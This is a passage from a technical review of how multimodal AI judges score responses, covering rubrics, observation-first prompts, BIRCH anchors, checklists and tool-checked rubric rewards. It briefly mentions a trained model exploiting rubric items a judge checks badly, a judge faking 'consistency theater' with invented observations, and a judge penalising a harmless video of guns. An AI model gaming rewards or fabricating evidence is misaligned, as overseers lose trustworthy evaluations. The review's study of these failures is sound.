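GPT-5 mini's results fit this account, since the three changes that add material reduce its stability more than the one that only alters the picture's appearance. The differences are small, though, and chance could explain some of them. Another hint comes from LLaVA-Critic, whose scores had a variance of 0.0 between runs with the plain prompt. If it is equally repeatable with the rubric-derivation prompt, its larger shifts come from the altered inputs rather than random variation.

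Two experiments would help separate these causes. The first would score the unchanged input twice with the rubric-derivation prompt to measure random variation, including variation in the rubrics. The second would reuse the original rubric for the altered version to measure how much more stable the scores become when the rubric stays fixed, as it does when written beforehand. The second experiment would work only for the robustness tests and the tests that change the image alone, because a saved rubric would reveal the question that the other tests remove or replace.

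A judge can become more sensitive without becoming less stable. Lee and colleagues ran four models under the plain prompt with and without built-in reasoning, and reasoning improved both sensitivity and stability in all four. For Claude Opus 4.5, it raised BD with a black image from 0.539 to 0.680 and average BC from 0.857 to 0.897. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved on both measures. The trade-off therefore seems specific to this prompt, and perhaps to these three judges, rather than a general effect of closer judging.

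### Do the judge's own items match what people want?

Lee and colleagues collected no human scores, so their results don't show whether the rubric-derivation prompt brings a judge's scores closer to people's. A judge can react correctly to a black picture and still derive rubric items that nobody cares about. The experiment also covers only three judges and one wording of the prompt.

Evidence from text gives some cause for concern. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares rubrics written by models and by people, includes a task that was not feasible as stated. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge this, while the model's rubric listed implementation details, such as the use of particular software libraries. The model accepted a response that met its list, although people rejected it for giving a misleading impression of completeness. The model also rejected a response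 that people accepted for being honest about its limits, because one item in its rubric demanded a complete solution.

Such omissions are common. The best automatic method in *RubricBench* recovered only 53.8% of what the human rubrics contained, even though it started from broad criteria that people had chosen, which is more help than the rubric-derivation prompt gives. In multimodal judging, a similar omission might be failing to check whether the question makes a false assumption about the picture. A judge that derives its rubric from the instruction alone could make the same assumption.

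A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that rubrics generated in a simple way lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of text judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. It also reports that rubrics tend to be consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. Two judges using the rubric-derivation prompt may therefore apply different standards and disagree, even if both read the image correctly.

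A judge may not follow even a good rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues with the same main title) tested this on health conversations. The researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the conversation and response unchanged, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict. The judges did so in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in the other. Some of them had probably formed an opinion of the response that the criterion didn't change. A multimodal judge could likewise decide that a response looks right and then mark the image-dependent items in its own rubric as met.

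## Recording what the image shows before judging the answer

Other procedures make the judge write down visual details before it reaches a verdict, so that it can check the response against them. If the judge describes the image without seeing the responses, it can't copy their mistakes, but it may leave out the detail in dispute. When it starts from the responses, it covers the right details but may repeat their errors.

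### From observations to scores

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, built a judge for pairwise comparison around a fixed chain of five stages. The judge has to write each stage under its own heading:

1. Observations: describe the picture in the question, then any picture in response A and in response B.
2. Claims: list the checkable claims that each response makes.
3. Verification: check each claim against the observations.
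4. Evaluation: compare the responses on a list of criteria for the task, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
5. Scores: give each response a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties.

Suppose one response to the shirt question gives the size as M and the other gives it as L. The judge first writes that the tag reads M, then lists both claims and marks L as inconsistent with the tag. It has therefore recorded the contradiction before it compares the responses on clarity or depth.

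Kumar and colleagues put observations first because research shows that models pay less attention to an image as their output gets longer. An ordinary judge writes its score at the end of a long explanation, when the image has the least influence. Early observations keep the visual information available as text, and the verification stage refers back to them.

This explanation is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues did not measure attention in their own judge. Some of the research they cite also concerns attention that fades across a model's layers rather than over the course of its output. Fading across layers affects the first word of the output as much as the last, so writing the observations early wouldn't avoid it.

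Recording observations first also does not guarantee that they come from the image, because the judge sees both responses in the same prompt and could copy from them. Recording them in a separate call that contains only the question and the image would prevent this, at least when the responses are text.

### How much the prompt adds without training

Kumar and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, to follow the chain and tested it on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. The figures below are pairwise accuracies in percent. "Mixed" responses combine text and generated pictures.

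| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Mixed | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, untrained | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

MJ1 scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro on average, but lower on mixed responses and on reasoning about images, the task closest to the shirt example. On text-to-image pairs, it also scores above the 74.4% that Kan and colleagues reported for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

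The prompt can explain only a small part of the 18.5-point gain over the untrained model. Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model 500 editing pairs and 500 reasoning pairs, once with an open-ended prompt and once with the chain. With the chain, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. The standard error of each difference is up to about 3 points, so chance could explain the reasoning gain and perhaps the editing gain.

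Besides the observations, the chain included a list of criteria, while the open-ended prompt only had the model compare the responses and pick the better one. A third prompt with the criteria but no observations would have shown which part helped.

The judge's performance probably came mostly from its training. It learned from about 70,000 examples chosen to match the benchmark's tasks, first by imitating worked judgements and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the right format, the right choice and a consistent choice. To test consistency, the training program swapped the two responses, along with their labels in the judge's observations, claims and checks, and had the judge rewrite only its evaluation and scores. The judge received the consistency reward if it still preferred the same response after the swap.

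Before this reward, the judge chose response A about twice as often as response B; afterwards, it chose them almost equally often. But a judge could also pass the consistency test by inventing observations that fit together. Kumar and colleagues call this "consistency theater" and think it would be difficult, but don't rule it out. Khanbayov and Kurban note that the swap reduces position bias without changing what is true of the image, and they have not yet audited MJ1.

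The missing experiment would train a judge on the same data with the same correctness reward but without the chain. That judge might also have reached 77%. But the chain may matter more once a model has learned to use it, in which case the test on the untrained model understates the chain's value.

### Preferring the more detailed answer

Even a correct observation helps only if the judge gives it enough weight. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* identifies a strong competing influence it calls informativeness, which is how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples.

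In one case, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. The first answer was that the name wasn't visible. The second gave a name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the second, although the same model correctly answered that the name wasn't visible when it was asked the question directly. The judge could therefore read the picture but relied on the response instead, which is one of the two kinds of perceptual failure described earlier.

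Common judging prompts partly encourage judges to neglect the image. They list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria, and a judge can assess all of these except accuracy from the text alone.

To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers without the image and choose the more informative answer. On samples of 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks, its choice matched that of human annotators in 91% and 94% of cases. They then divided the pairs according to which answer people had preferred overall:

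informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where people preferred the less informative one

On the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o judged 85.3% of the first group correctly and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59.0 points. The second figure is far below chance, so detail misled the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points.

A judge can have a low bias and still be inaccurate, since one that chose at random would have a bias of zero. Phi-4-multimodal had a bias of 29.5 points but chose correctly in only 59.2% of all pairs. The measure also assumes that people who preferred the less informative answer did so because it was more accurate. If some of them preferred it because it was shorter, part of the measured bias is a difference in taste.

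Length explains some of the effect. The researchers padded the shorter answer in each pair with repetition that added no information, and kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Telling a judge to ignore length would therefore leave most of the bias.

The judges made some use of the image, since removing it raised the bias by up to 18.6 points. Khanbayov and Kurban object to the study's other main measure, the difference in average accuracy with and without the image, because it can hide changes in verdict that cancel out. This result supports their objection.

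### Correcting the answers before comparing them

An obvious remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and compare the two responses with its own answer. The researchers tested this, and also tried having the judge write a caption of the image first. Their own method, BIRCH, starts from the responses instead:

1. The judge checks each response against the image. It corrects false details and removes unsupported ones, with an explanation.
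2. It merges the corrected responses into a single text, the "anchor".
3. It compares the original responses with the anchor and chooses the better one.

In the published example, a response identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The anchor describes it as a commercial airliner and includes a note that the picture isn't enough to confirm the aircraft type. The first two steps use one model call, and the third uses another.

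The researchers tested eight judges. The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of six of them on the 2024 benchmark:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Caption first | Own answer first | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
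| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

BIRCH was the best method for all eight judges, here and on a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points, while captions changed it by less than two points in either direction. Having the judge answer first also takes an extra call, so more computation alone doesn't explain BIRCH's advantage.

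Captions and independent answers fail because they leave things out. In the park example, the caption didn't mention whether a name was visible, and the judge accepted the invented one. In another case, the judge's own answer omitted the position of a road sign, and the judge rejected a response that gave the position correctly. The errors were opposite because the judge handled claims that its notes neither supported nor contradicted in different ways. MJ1's prompt has no rule for such claims either. BIRCH largely avoids the problem because the responses determine which details the judge looks up.

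When GPT-4o answered the question first, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% where the more informative response was wrong, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% where that response was right. With BIRCH, accuracy rose in both cases, to 45.3% and 90.1%. Bias fell most for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, by 17 points, from 52.9 to 35.9.

A large bias remains. When the more informative response is the wrong choice, GPT-4o with BIRCH still scores below chance, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B scores about at chance (50.7%).

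The two LLaVA models gained the least. The researchers attribute this to the models' weak vision, which limits how many errors they can correct. GPT-5's ratings of the anchors support this explanation. The original responses averaged 3.1 and 3.2, while anchors from LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7 and anchors from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4. Phi-4-multimodal also gained little, because it had less bias to remove.

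BIRCH roughly doubled the time per item, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for the one model timed. Before running the tests, the researchers corrected human preferences they considered mistaken. They used the same corrected labels for every method, but corrections that favour answers matching the picture may give an advantage to a method designed to find those answers.

### Judging from a description alone

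If written evidence were good enough, the judge wouldn't need the image at all, and developers could use a text-only model. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2024 on about a tenth of their data. The judges received either a detailed description by GPT-4V in place of the image, or neither. The table gives the correlation of their scores with human scores:

| Judge | Neither | Description only |
|---|---|---|
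| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.126 | 0.060 |

The 0.435 figure comes from GPT-4V, a multimodal model working without the image, although the paper's text presents it as evidence that text-only models can judge multimodal tasks. For the three text-only models, adding the description lowered the correlation. They may have handled the longer prompt poorly, though nobody tested this, and text models have improved a lot since.

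GPT-4V's correlation on the full benchmark was 0.490 when it was given the image, which suggests that a description recovers most of the image's value, though the smaller sample may not be comparable to the full benchmark. In pairwise comparisons without ties, GPT-4V scored 0.868 on the sample with neither image nor description, compared with 0.773 on the full benchmark with the image. Adding the description raised the sample score only to 0.878.

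More recently, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, trained one model to extract facts from a picture and another to label each step of a solution as right or wrong. The first model sees the picture and the question but not the solution, so it can't copy the solution's mistakes. It writes the facts in a fixed structure that covers measurements, relations such as parallel lines, and how parts fit together.

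They then changed the evidence the judge received. The results are macro-F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the judge identifies right steps and wrong steps, giving the two equal weight.

| Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and structured facts | 67.5 |
| Image and caption | 63.4 |
| Image only | 62.1 |
| Image and scrambled facts | 59.8 |
| Structured facts only | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |

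Adding the caption to the image improved the judge's performance by only 1.3 points, much as in the BIRCH tests, while adding the structured facts improved it by 5.4. Removing the image lowered performance by 12.5 points, even when the judge still had the facts. This drop may be exaggerated because the judge was trained with images, but the written facts clearly could not replace the image.

Descriptions can work much better when they are accurate and cover what matters, as the exact written accounts in the grid-world test did. A model's description may contain errors or leave out something important.

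### Giving the judge both the image and a description

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) supplies both kinds of evidence. Its safety benchmark has 6,448 prompts from six Asia-Pacific countries. Each prompt combines a text and a picture that seem harmless separately but together raise a danger or a cultural taboo, such as "Should I eat this?" with a picture of castor beans. A judge can't assess the reply without knowing what the picture shows.

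The judge receives the user's text, the image, a reference description of the image, the country and the graded model's reply. Its prompt also contains rubrics for safety and cultural appropriateness, along with worked examples. The judge first analyses the text, image and country, then reasons about the user's intention, the risks and local norms before assigning labels. Parrish and colleagues include the image so that the judge can check the graded model's reading of it without repeating any errors in the description.

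The published outline of the prompt has no instruction for cases where the image and the description disagree. A judge may rely on the text because it is easier to use than the image, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the travel bag. Parrish and colleagues report no comparison of judges given only the image, only the description, or both, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

A reference description of the image can also protect against the judge's own errors. Three leading models were shown a picture of camphor cubes and asked in Tamil whether the user could eat them. All three mistook the cubes for sugar, though camphor is poisonous. A judge that made the same mistake would approve a reply that called the cubes safe. The benchmark combines judges from different model families, which wouldn't help if they all made this mistake, but a reference description that named camphor would.

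The project also has a separate model that rates the general quality of replies, and this model receives only the description. On 68 English replies to Korean prompts, its ratings of factual accuracy matched people's 71% of the time, compared with 83–90% in the other six groups. The published rates imply that it marked 31 of the 68 replies as inaccurate, and that people marked only 12 of those 31 as inaccurate. Descriptions in the published examples can be as short as "Singapore River", which would be too little for the rater to confirm other details in a reply. This may explain some of the false alarms, but the study doesn't test it.

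### When the first observation is wrong

A written observation can make a misreading more harmful. In the bicycle chart from the previous section, the correct answer is that March was highest with 50 sales, 30 more than in January. If the judge misreads the March bar as 60, it will mark both the 50 and the 30 as false, while a rival response that gives 60 and 40 will pass both checks. The judge will seem to have carefully found two separate errors in the correct response, but both come from one misreading. Chen and colleagues suspected that early errors of this kind caused their three-step prompt of 2024 to lower agreement with people.

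Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an inaccurate record makes a judge perform worse. With scrambled facts, the judge scored 59.8, compared with 62.1 when it had only the image. They also randomly altered a growing share of the facts, and accuracy fell steadily for every judge they tested. The drop was small at first, so a few small errors need not ruin the verdict.

Another condition removed some of the facts, and macro-F1 fell to 35.8, far below the result with no facts at all. A judge that gave every step the same label would score about that if the label were correct for slightly more than half of them. This judge may therefore have stopped distinguishing between steps, which makes the result a poor guide to the effect of ordinary omissions.

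Kumar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their untrained judge the wrong pictures. Its accuracy was close to chance with both a blank grey square and a picture from another item, but its consistency after the swap was lowest with the picture from another item. They attribute this to the judge describing the wrong scene accurately, so that its observations conflicted with the responses. With the grey square, it invented observations, which sometimes happened to fit the responses.

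BIRCH can fail at either stage. In one published case, the correct answer was 5,200 million, but one response gave 5.2 million and the judge put the wrong figure in the anchor. In another, the anchor was sound, and the correct response was that a balloon contained a light gas, but the judge preferred a more informative response that didn't specify what was in the balloon.

Reducing the judge's confidence when the record and the response disagree can limit the damage. In the system by Wang and colleagues, the model that solves the problem lists the visual claims behind its steps, and the program gives each claim a support value from 0 to 1 according to how well it matches the extracted facts. The program then combines the values into a reliability score with a geometric mean, so one badly supported claim lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. If three claims have a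 support of 1 and a fourth has 0.01, the ordinary average is about 0.75, but the geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.01, or about 0.32.

The judge's reward for a step runs from −1 to 1. The program multiplies the reward for each image-dependent step by a factor between 0 and 1, which is small when reliability is low. With a factor of 0.2, a reward of 0.8 becomes 0.16 and a reward of −0.8 becomes −0.16. Low reliability therefore moves the verdict toward neutral rather than toward failure, which is appropriate when either the solver or the fact extractor may have misread the picture.

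This factor can't turn a positive reward into a negative one, so it matters mainly for ranking whole solutions. When the system chose the best of eight solutions from the smallest solver tested, accuracy was 41.7%, compared with 41.4% for an earlier verifier, VisualPRM, and 32.8% for the solver without reranking. With the largest solver, accuracy was 55.2% for the system and 50.7% for VisualPRM. The two verifiers were also trained differently, so the factor may not explain the whole difference.

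The reliability score covers the entire solution, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. If the extractor misreads the March bar, a correct solution loses weight on every step that uses the chart, including the one that reads January correctly. A solution that misreads the March bar the same way keeps its full weight.

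## Giving the judge a written rubric or checklist

Fixing the rubric beforehand removes the variation that comes from a judge writing a new one for every score, and it lets a person correct bad items before they affect any scores. But any badly worded item that remains affects the score of every response the judge checks against it.

### What to put in the rubric

Rubric items can be general or specific to one task. A general item such as "accurate" works for every question but leaves the judge to decide what to check. A specific item, such as whether the response gives 50 as the March figure on the bicycle chart, specifies what to check, but someone has to write new ones for each question.

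*Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that return several kinds of output at once, uses specific rubrics written by an outside vendor, aiming for 4 to 12 items per kind of output. For a request to teach crochet, the items include whether the video shows multiple patterns and whether it demonstrates how to move the fingers, yarn and hook. Each item makes sense without the request, so a judge can check it against the video alone.

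Judges may fail to apply a standard that nobody has written down. When Asgari and colleagues asked for a free-form verdict on security reports, without telling the judges to check completeness, every judge passed all the correct reports. But Claude Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a finding, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus passed 75.0%.

The judge can score each rubric item with a yes or no, or with a grade. A yes or no suits a plain fact, such as whether the answer names the month with the highest sales, while a grade allows partial credit. Items can also have different weights, so that the sales figures count for more than the length of the answer.

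For images, the most important feature of a rubric item is whether it includes the fact to check. "Gives the right March figure" requires the judge to read the chart, while "gives 50 for March" lets it compare two pieces of text. Judges are much better at comparing texts, as their near-perfect reaction to a wrong question showed. Including the fact makes the check easier, provided the item's writer read the chart correctly.

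### One call for the whole list or one call per item

A judge can check the whole rubric in one call or each item in a separate call. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on text, with and without having the judge write a reason before each verdict. The figures are balanced accuracies, which average the judge's accuracy on items the response meets and its accuracy on items the response fails, so guessing gives 50%.

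| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, no reasons | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole list, with reasons | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One call per item, no reasons | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One call per item, with reasons | 82.2% | 77.4% |

The test set probably exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. Pan and colleagues had four judges check each whole list in one call and discarded every item on which all four agreed, which left the items on which whole-list judging was already unreliable. For the easier part of the set, the reference answer is also the verdict the four judges agreed on when they rechecked the items one at a time.

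Different judges also gave more similar scores when they checked each item in a separate call and gave reasons. On another benchmark, three judges' scores for the same model's responses ranged from 55% to 80% when they checked whole lists without giving reasons, but only from 62% to 74% with separate calls and reasons.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that switching between the whole-list procedure and separate calls changed 24.3% of verdicts for a judge called Luna, 22.6% for DeepSeek and 11.6% for Gemini. Much of this may be ordinary variation between runs. On items with graded scales, simply repeating the whole-list procedure changed 16.3% of Luna's verdicts, and repeating the separate calls changed 13.4%.

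Separate calls cost more, especially with images, because each call must resend the image. A detailed rubric may also do little to help a weak judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, found that judging a report in small pieces consistently helped judges detect errors, but scoring separate rubric dimensions helped mainly when the judge was strong enough to apply them reliably.

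### Three prompts on fifteen tasks

*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest multimodal comparison of general criteria and specific checklists. It covers 15 tasks with 100 queries each. In the five understanding tasks, a model gives text answers about text, images, video, audio, or video with audio. In the ten generation tasks, it produces or edits an image, video or audio clip. Four models answered each query, giving 6,000 responses to score from 1 to 5 and 3,000 pairs to compare, with ties allowed.

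Five models served as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Each worked under three conditions, always giving its reasons first:

- **Overall:** the judge gives a single verdict on general quality.
- **Rubric:** the judge assesses six general criteria, which are relevance, trustworthiness, creativity, clarity, coherence and completeness.
- **Checklist:** the judge also receives questions specific to the query. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted them and people selected the final items, about 19 per query.

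The table averages the five judges' published results. Scoring figures are Pearson correlations with human scores, and pairwise figures are accuracies with ties included.

| Task | Overall | Rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, understanding | 0.437 | 0.535 | 0.624 |
| Scoring, generation | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.442 |
| Pairwise, understanding | 59.1% | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| Pairwise, generation | 51.7% | 44.1% | 47.1% |

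Checklists helped most with scoring. On understanding tasks, the correlation for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best judge, rose from 0.456 in the overall condition to 0.745 with the checklist. Its exact agreement with human scores rose from 37.5% to 54.6%.

In pairwise comparison, the average gain on understanding tasks was small, but the checklist's effect varied widely between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 60.5% to 70.6% with the checklist, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 58.1% to 53.9%. On generation tasks, GPT-4o fell from 52.6% to 30.3%, slightly below what it would get by picking at random among the first response, the second and a tie.

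The overall condition compares the judge's single overall verdict with people's overall verdict, while the rubric and checklist conditions compare its verdicts on the six criteria with people's verdicts on the same criteria. The published shares of each choice reflect this difference. With 200 pairs per task, they are multiples of 1/200 for the overall condition and 1/1,200 for the others. Some of the change between the first two columns may therefore come from the change in what the judge had to match, which makes the overall condition an imperfect baseline for the other two.

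The rubric and checklist conditions use the same human verdicts, so they are easier to compare. Moving from the rubric to the checklist raised the scoring correlation for all five judges on understanding tasks and for four on generation tasks. It changed pairwise accuracy by less than three points for most judges, but the two Gemini 2.0 models regained about eight points on generation tasks. The general criteria had caused most of the loss in accuracy for those two models.

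Even this comparison may favour the checklist. In the published examples, annotators explain their verdicts by going through the checklist items, so they and the judge were applying the same written standard. The comparison is useful to a developer who wants a judge to follow a standard, but it doesn't show that the scores match what people would prefer without one. Ten of the twelve annotators were also authors of the paper.

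### When every comparison is a tie

Criteria can do harm by making a judge stop distinguishing between responses, as happened with GPT-4o in pairwise comparisons. With the checklist, it called every comparison of edited videos a tie. People called only 3% of them ties, so its accuracy on that task fell from 78% in the overall condition to 3%. It also called every comparison of edited images a tie, but its accuracy there rose from 49% to 69%, only because people had called 69% of those comparisons ties.

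Pu and colleagues blame criteria that don't suit the output. For example, coherence means little for a sound effect made to match a silent video. When two responses seem equal on such a criterion, people tend to choose the one that is better overall, whereas AI judges often call a tie. A criterion that both responses meet still adds something to a score, but it doesn't help a judge choose between them.

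Poor perception also contributed to the judge's errors. One task was to turn a green aurora red and yellow. A person chose the first video because it had made the change, but GPT-4o wrote that neither video had changed the colours and called a tie. The checklist already had an item specifically about the red and yellow, so a better item would not have helped.

### The harmless guns

A checklist can also make a judge too strict. One generation model received an audio clip of regular sounds that could have been typing or gunshots and produced a video showing guns. A human rater gave the video 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness because it contained no violence or blood.

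One checklist item was whether the video, if it depicted a gunshot, did so responsibly and avoided harmful depictions of violence or unsafe behaviour. Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the guns themselves as harmful and gave the video a 2, writing that showing guns without proper context could promote unsafe behaviour. It also counted the guns against the video under another item, which covered whether the video had added anything not present in the audio.

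The checklist accounts for only part of the error. With the general rubric alone, the same judge had already given the video a 3, reasoning that showing guns might not be safe. That rubric's definition of trustworthiness includes safety, which allowed this reading. A checklist item that named the forbidden content, such as an injury or a threat to a person, would have made the reading harder to justify.

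In another case, the checklist corrected a creativity score that was too high. Under the general rubric, the judge gave a 4 to a response that accurately described a bell in an Olympic video. When the judge used the checklist, which included questions about fresh language and imaginative connections, the score dropped to 2, the same as the human score.

### Can a judge keep criteria apart?

A rubric with several criteria is useful only if the judge can rate one response better on some criteria and the other better on the rest. In Pu and colleagues' understanding tasks, people's verdicts on separate criteria were fairly independent of their overall preference, but the AI judges' verdicts on those criteria tended to follow the judges' own overall verdicts.

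*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability directly with 25 judges. It uses 425 prompts with images, each with two responses and human preferences on several criteria. The criteria for the 299 open-ended prompts are completeness, visual grounding, factuality, expressiveness and clarity. The other 126 prompts involve reasoning with checkable answers, with criteria that include logic, exploration and efficiency. Each call asked the judge about only one criterion, so the criteria could not interfere with one another.

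The benchmark has three measures:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge matches people on every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity covers prompts on which people preferred different responses under different criteria. It is the share on which the judge also splits its choices between at least two of the conflicting criteria, even if it gets them the wrong way round.
- The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both choices right.

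Suppose people prefer response A for completeness and expressiveness but B for factuality. A judge that chooses A on every criterion gets two of the three criteria right but scores zero on all three measures. A judge that chooses B for completeness, A for expressiveness and B for factuality also gets two right. It fails on pluralistic accuracy but shows trade-off sensitivity, and it matches one of the two conflicts.

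| Measure | Best, open-ended | Best, reasoning | Coin toss with three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic accuracy | o4-mini, 32.8% | o4-mini, 53.2% | 12.5% |
| Trade-off sensitivity | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.5% | GPT-4o, 84.4% | 75% |
| Conflict matching | GPT-4o, 44.9% | o4-mini, 65.8% | 25% |

The last column follows from the definitions and is not in the paper. It shows that trade-off sensitivity is a poor measure of skill, because a judge that chooses at random on each criterion will often prefer different responses on different criteria. A low value is still informative. UnifiedReward-7B, a model trained for judging, scored 16.5% on the open-ended prompts, so it nearly always chose the same response whatever the criterion.

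Pluralistic accuracy is low mainly because a judge must get every criterion for a prompt right, so ordinary errors on single criteria accumulate. On open-ended prompts, o4-mini was right on 69.7% of single criteria, and a prompt has 3.3 criteria on average. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 30% of prompts, close to the observed 32.8%.

The test is also harder than everyday judging because Xiong and colleagues dropped pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, then mainly kept pairs with conflicting criteria. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements raised o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy to 37.1% on open-ended prompts and 57.9% on reasoning, but the effect was inconsistent for most other models.

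Training on overall preferences did little to help judges separate criteria. All three judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on visual grounding, but only R1-Reward beat the base model's pluralistic accuracy on both kinds of prompt, and it still scored below 20%.

### Writing the visual facts into the rubric

If each item contains the fact to check, the judge doesn't need the picture. A team from Johns Hopkins University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company StepFun built a benchmark for image descriptions on this principle. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, chose 1,038 images full of detail, such as crowded scenes, forms and app screens, and produced the rubrics in four steps:

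1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8 each describe the image. They then compare, rank and rewrite the descriptions for up to two rounds.
2. The team discards the image unless the three models agree on one best description. Human annotators check and correct the descriptions that remain, which average 770 words.
3. Gemini 3 Pro turns the essential facts into "must-right" items, about four per image.
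4. It also compares the description with those of other models and turns their mistakes into "easy-wrong" items, about six per image.

For a photograph of a vegetable display, one must-right item requires the response to mention vegetables or fresh produce. One easy-wrong item requires it to identify the vegetable in the bottom-left corner as broccoli, and another forbids any mention of people. The prompt for must-right items in natural scenes calls for general terms, such as "car" instead of a particular model, so that a short but correct description can pass.

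GPT-OSS-120B then checks each model's description against the items, using only text. If the description fails any must-right item, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of easy-wrong items it passes.

Wei and colleagues tested how stable these scores are. They scored 25 models on random samples of 20% to 80% of the items and found that larger samples gave steadier scores. This supports using more items, though almost any average becomes steadier with a larger sample. They also replaced the judge with GPT-5.5. The original judge's scores were about 6% lower, but both judges ranked three models in the same order. This was an easy test because the three models' scores were far apart, at 70.1%, 51.8% and 36.0%.

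Longer descriptions did not score much higher. The correlation between length and score was −0.079 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is compatible with no relation, and 0.172 for Kimi K2.6.

The benchmark also ranked five models in the same order as Vision Arena, where people vote on models' responses to images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.916 with the Arena's ratings, much higher than those of two older description benchmarks, but five models is a small sample. The paper credits the zero-score rule with improving the match. The rule was not needed to reproduce the human ranking, though, because ranking the five models by their plain share of easy-wrong items passed gives the same order.

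None of these checks removes the peer review or derives the items directly from the image, so they don't show how much the long descriptions contribute. Seed and Gemini models lead the benchmark, and earlier models from both families wrote the descriptions. The leading models may be the best at interpreting images, or the rubrics may favour the details that those families tend to mention.

A text-only judge cannot misread the picture, but it can catch only the errors that the rubric covers. If a description includes a nonexistent bicycle beside the vegetables and no rubric item mentions bicycles, the score does not drop. The easy-wrong items reduce this problem by targeting mistakes that models have already made, but a new model may make different ones.

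### Passing checks to tools

When a rubric supplies the reward in training, a model can learn to exploit any item that the judge checks badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) limited this risk by leaving as many decisions as possible to ordinary programs.

Each item in their rubrics has a statement to check, a reference and a weight. The weight is 1 for supplementary information, 2 for something important and 3 for a key element. Essential items cover what the question asks for, and additional items cover other relevant facts or intermediate steps. Good results on additional items can't make up for a failed essential one.

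For the bicycle chart, an essential item of weight 3 might be that the response states how many more bicycles the shop sold in March than in January. The reference would name a tool that compares mathematical expressions and give it the target, 30. The judge only copies out the number in the response, and the tool compares it with the target. The judge isn't shown the target, so it can't fill in the right answer by mistake.

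The other tools compare text, times, lists, and points or boxes marked on an image. In the test data, about 61% of items went to a tool. For the rest, the judge compared the response with a written reference and gave 0, 0.5 or 1.

Several models draft each rubric, and another step keeps the items that most of them included. When a trusted answer is available, the drafting model must also confirm that it passes every essential item. This guards against the problem Asgari and colleagues found, where model-written checks rejected nearly all correct reports.

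The judge needed training. Before training, it handled 71.7% of items correctly, partly because it often chose the wrong tool or procedure. Training raised this to 95.0%, and raised its share of responses with no mistake on any item from 51.9% to 87.3%. The reference verdicts came from several leading models instead of people, so these figures measure agreement with those models.

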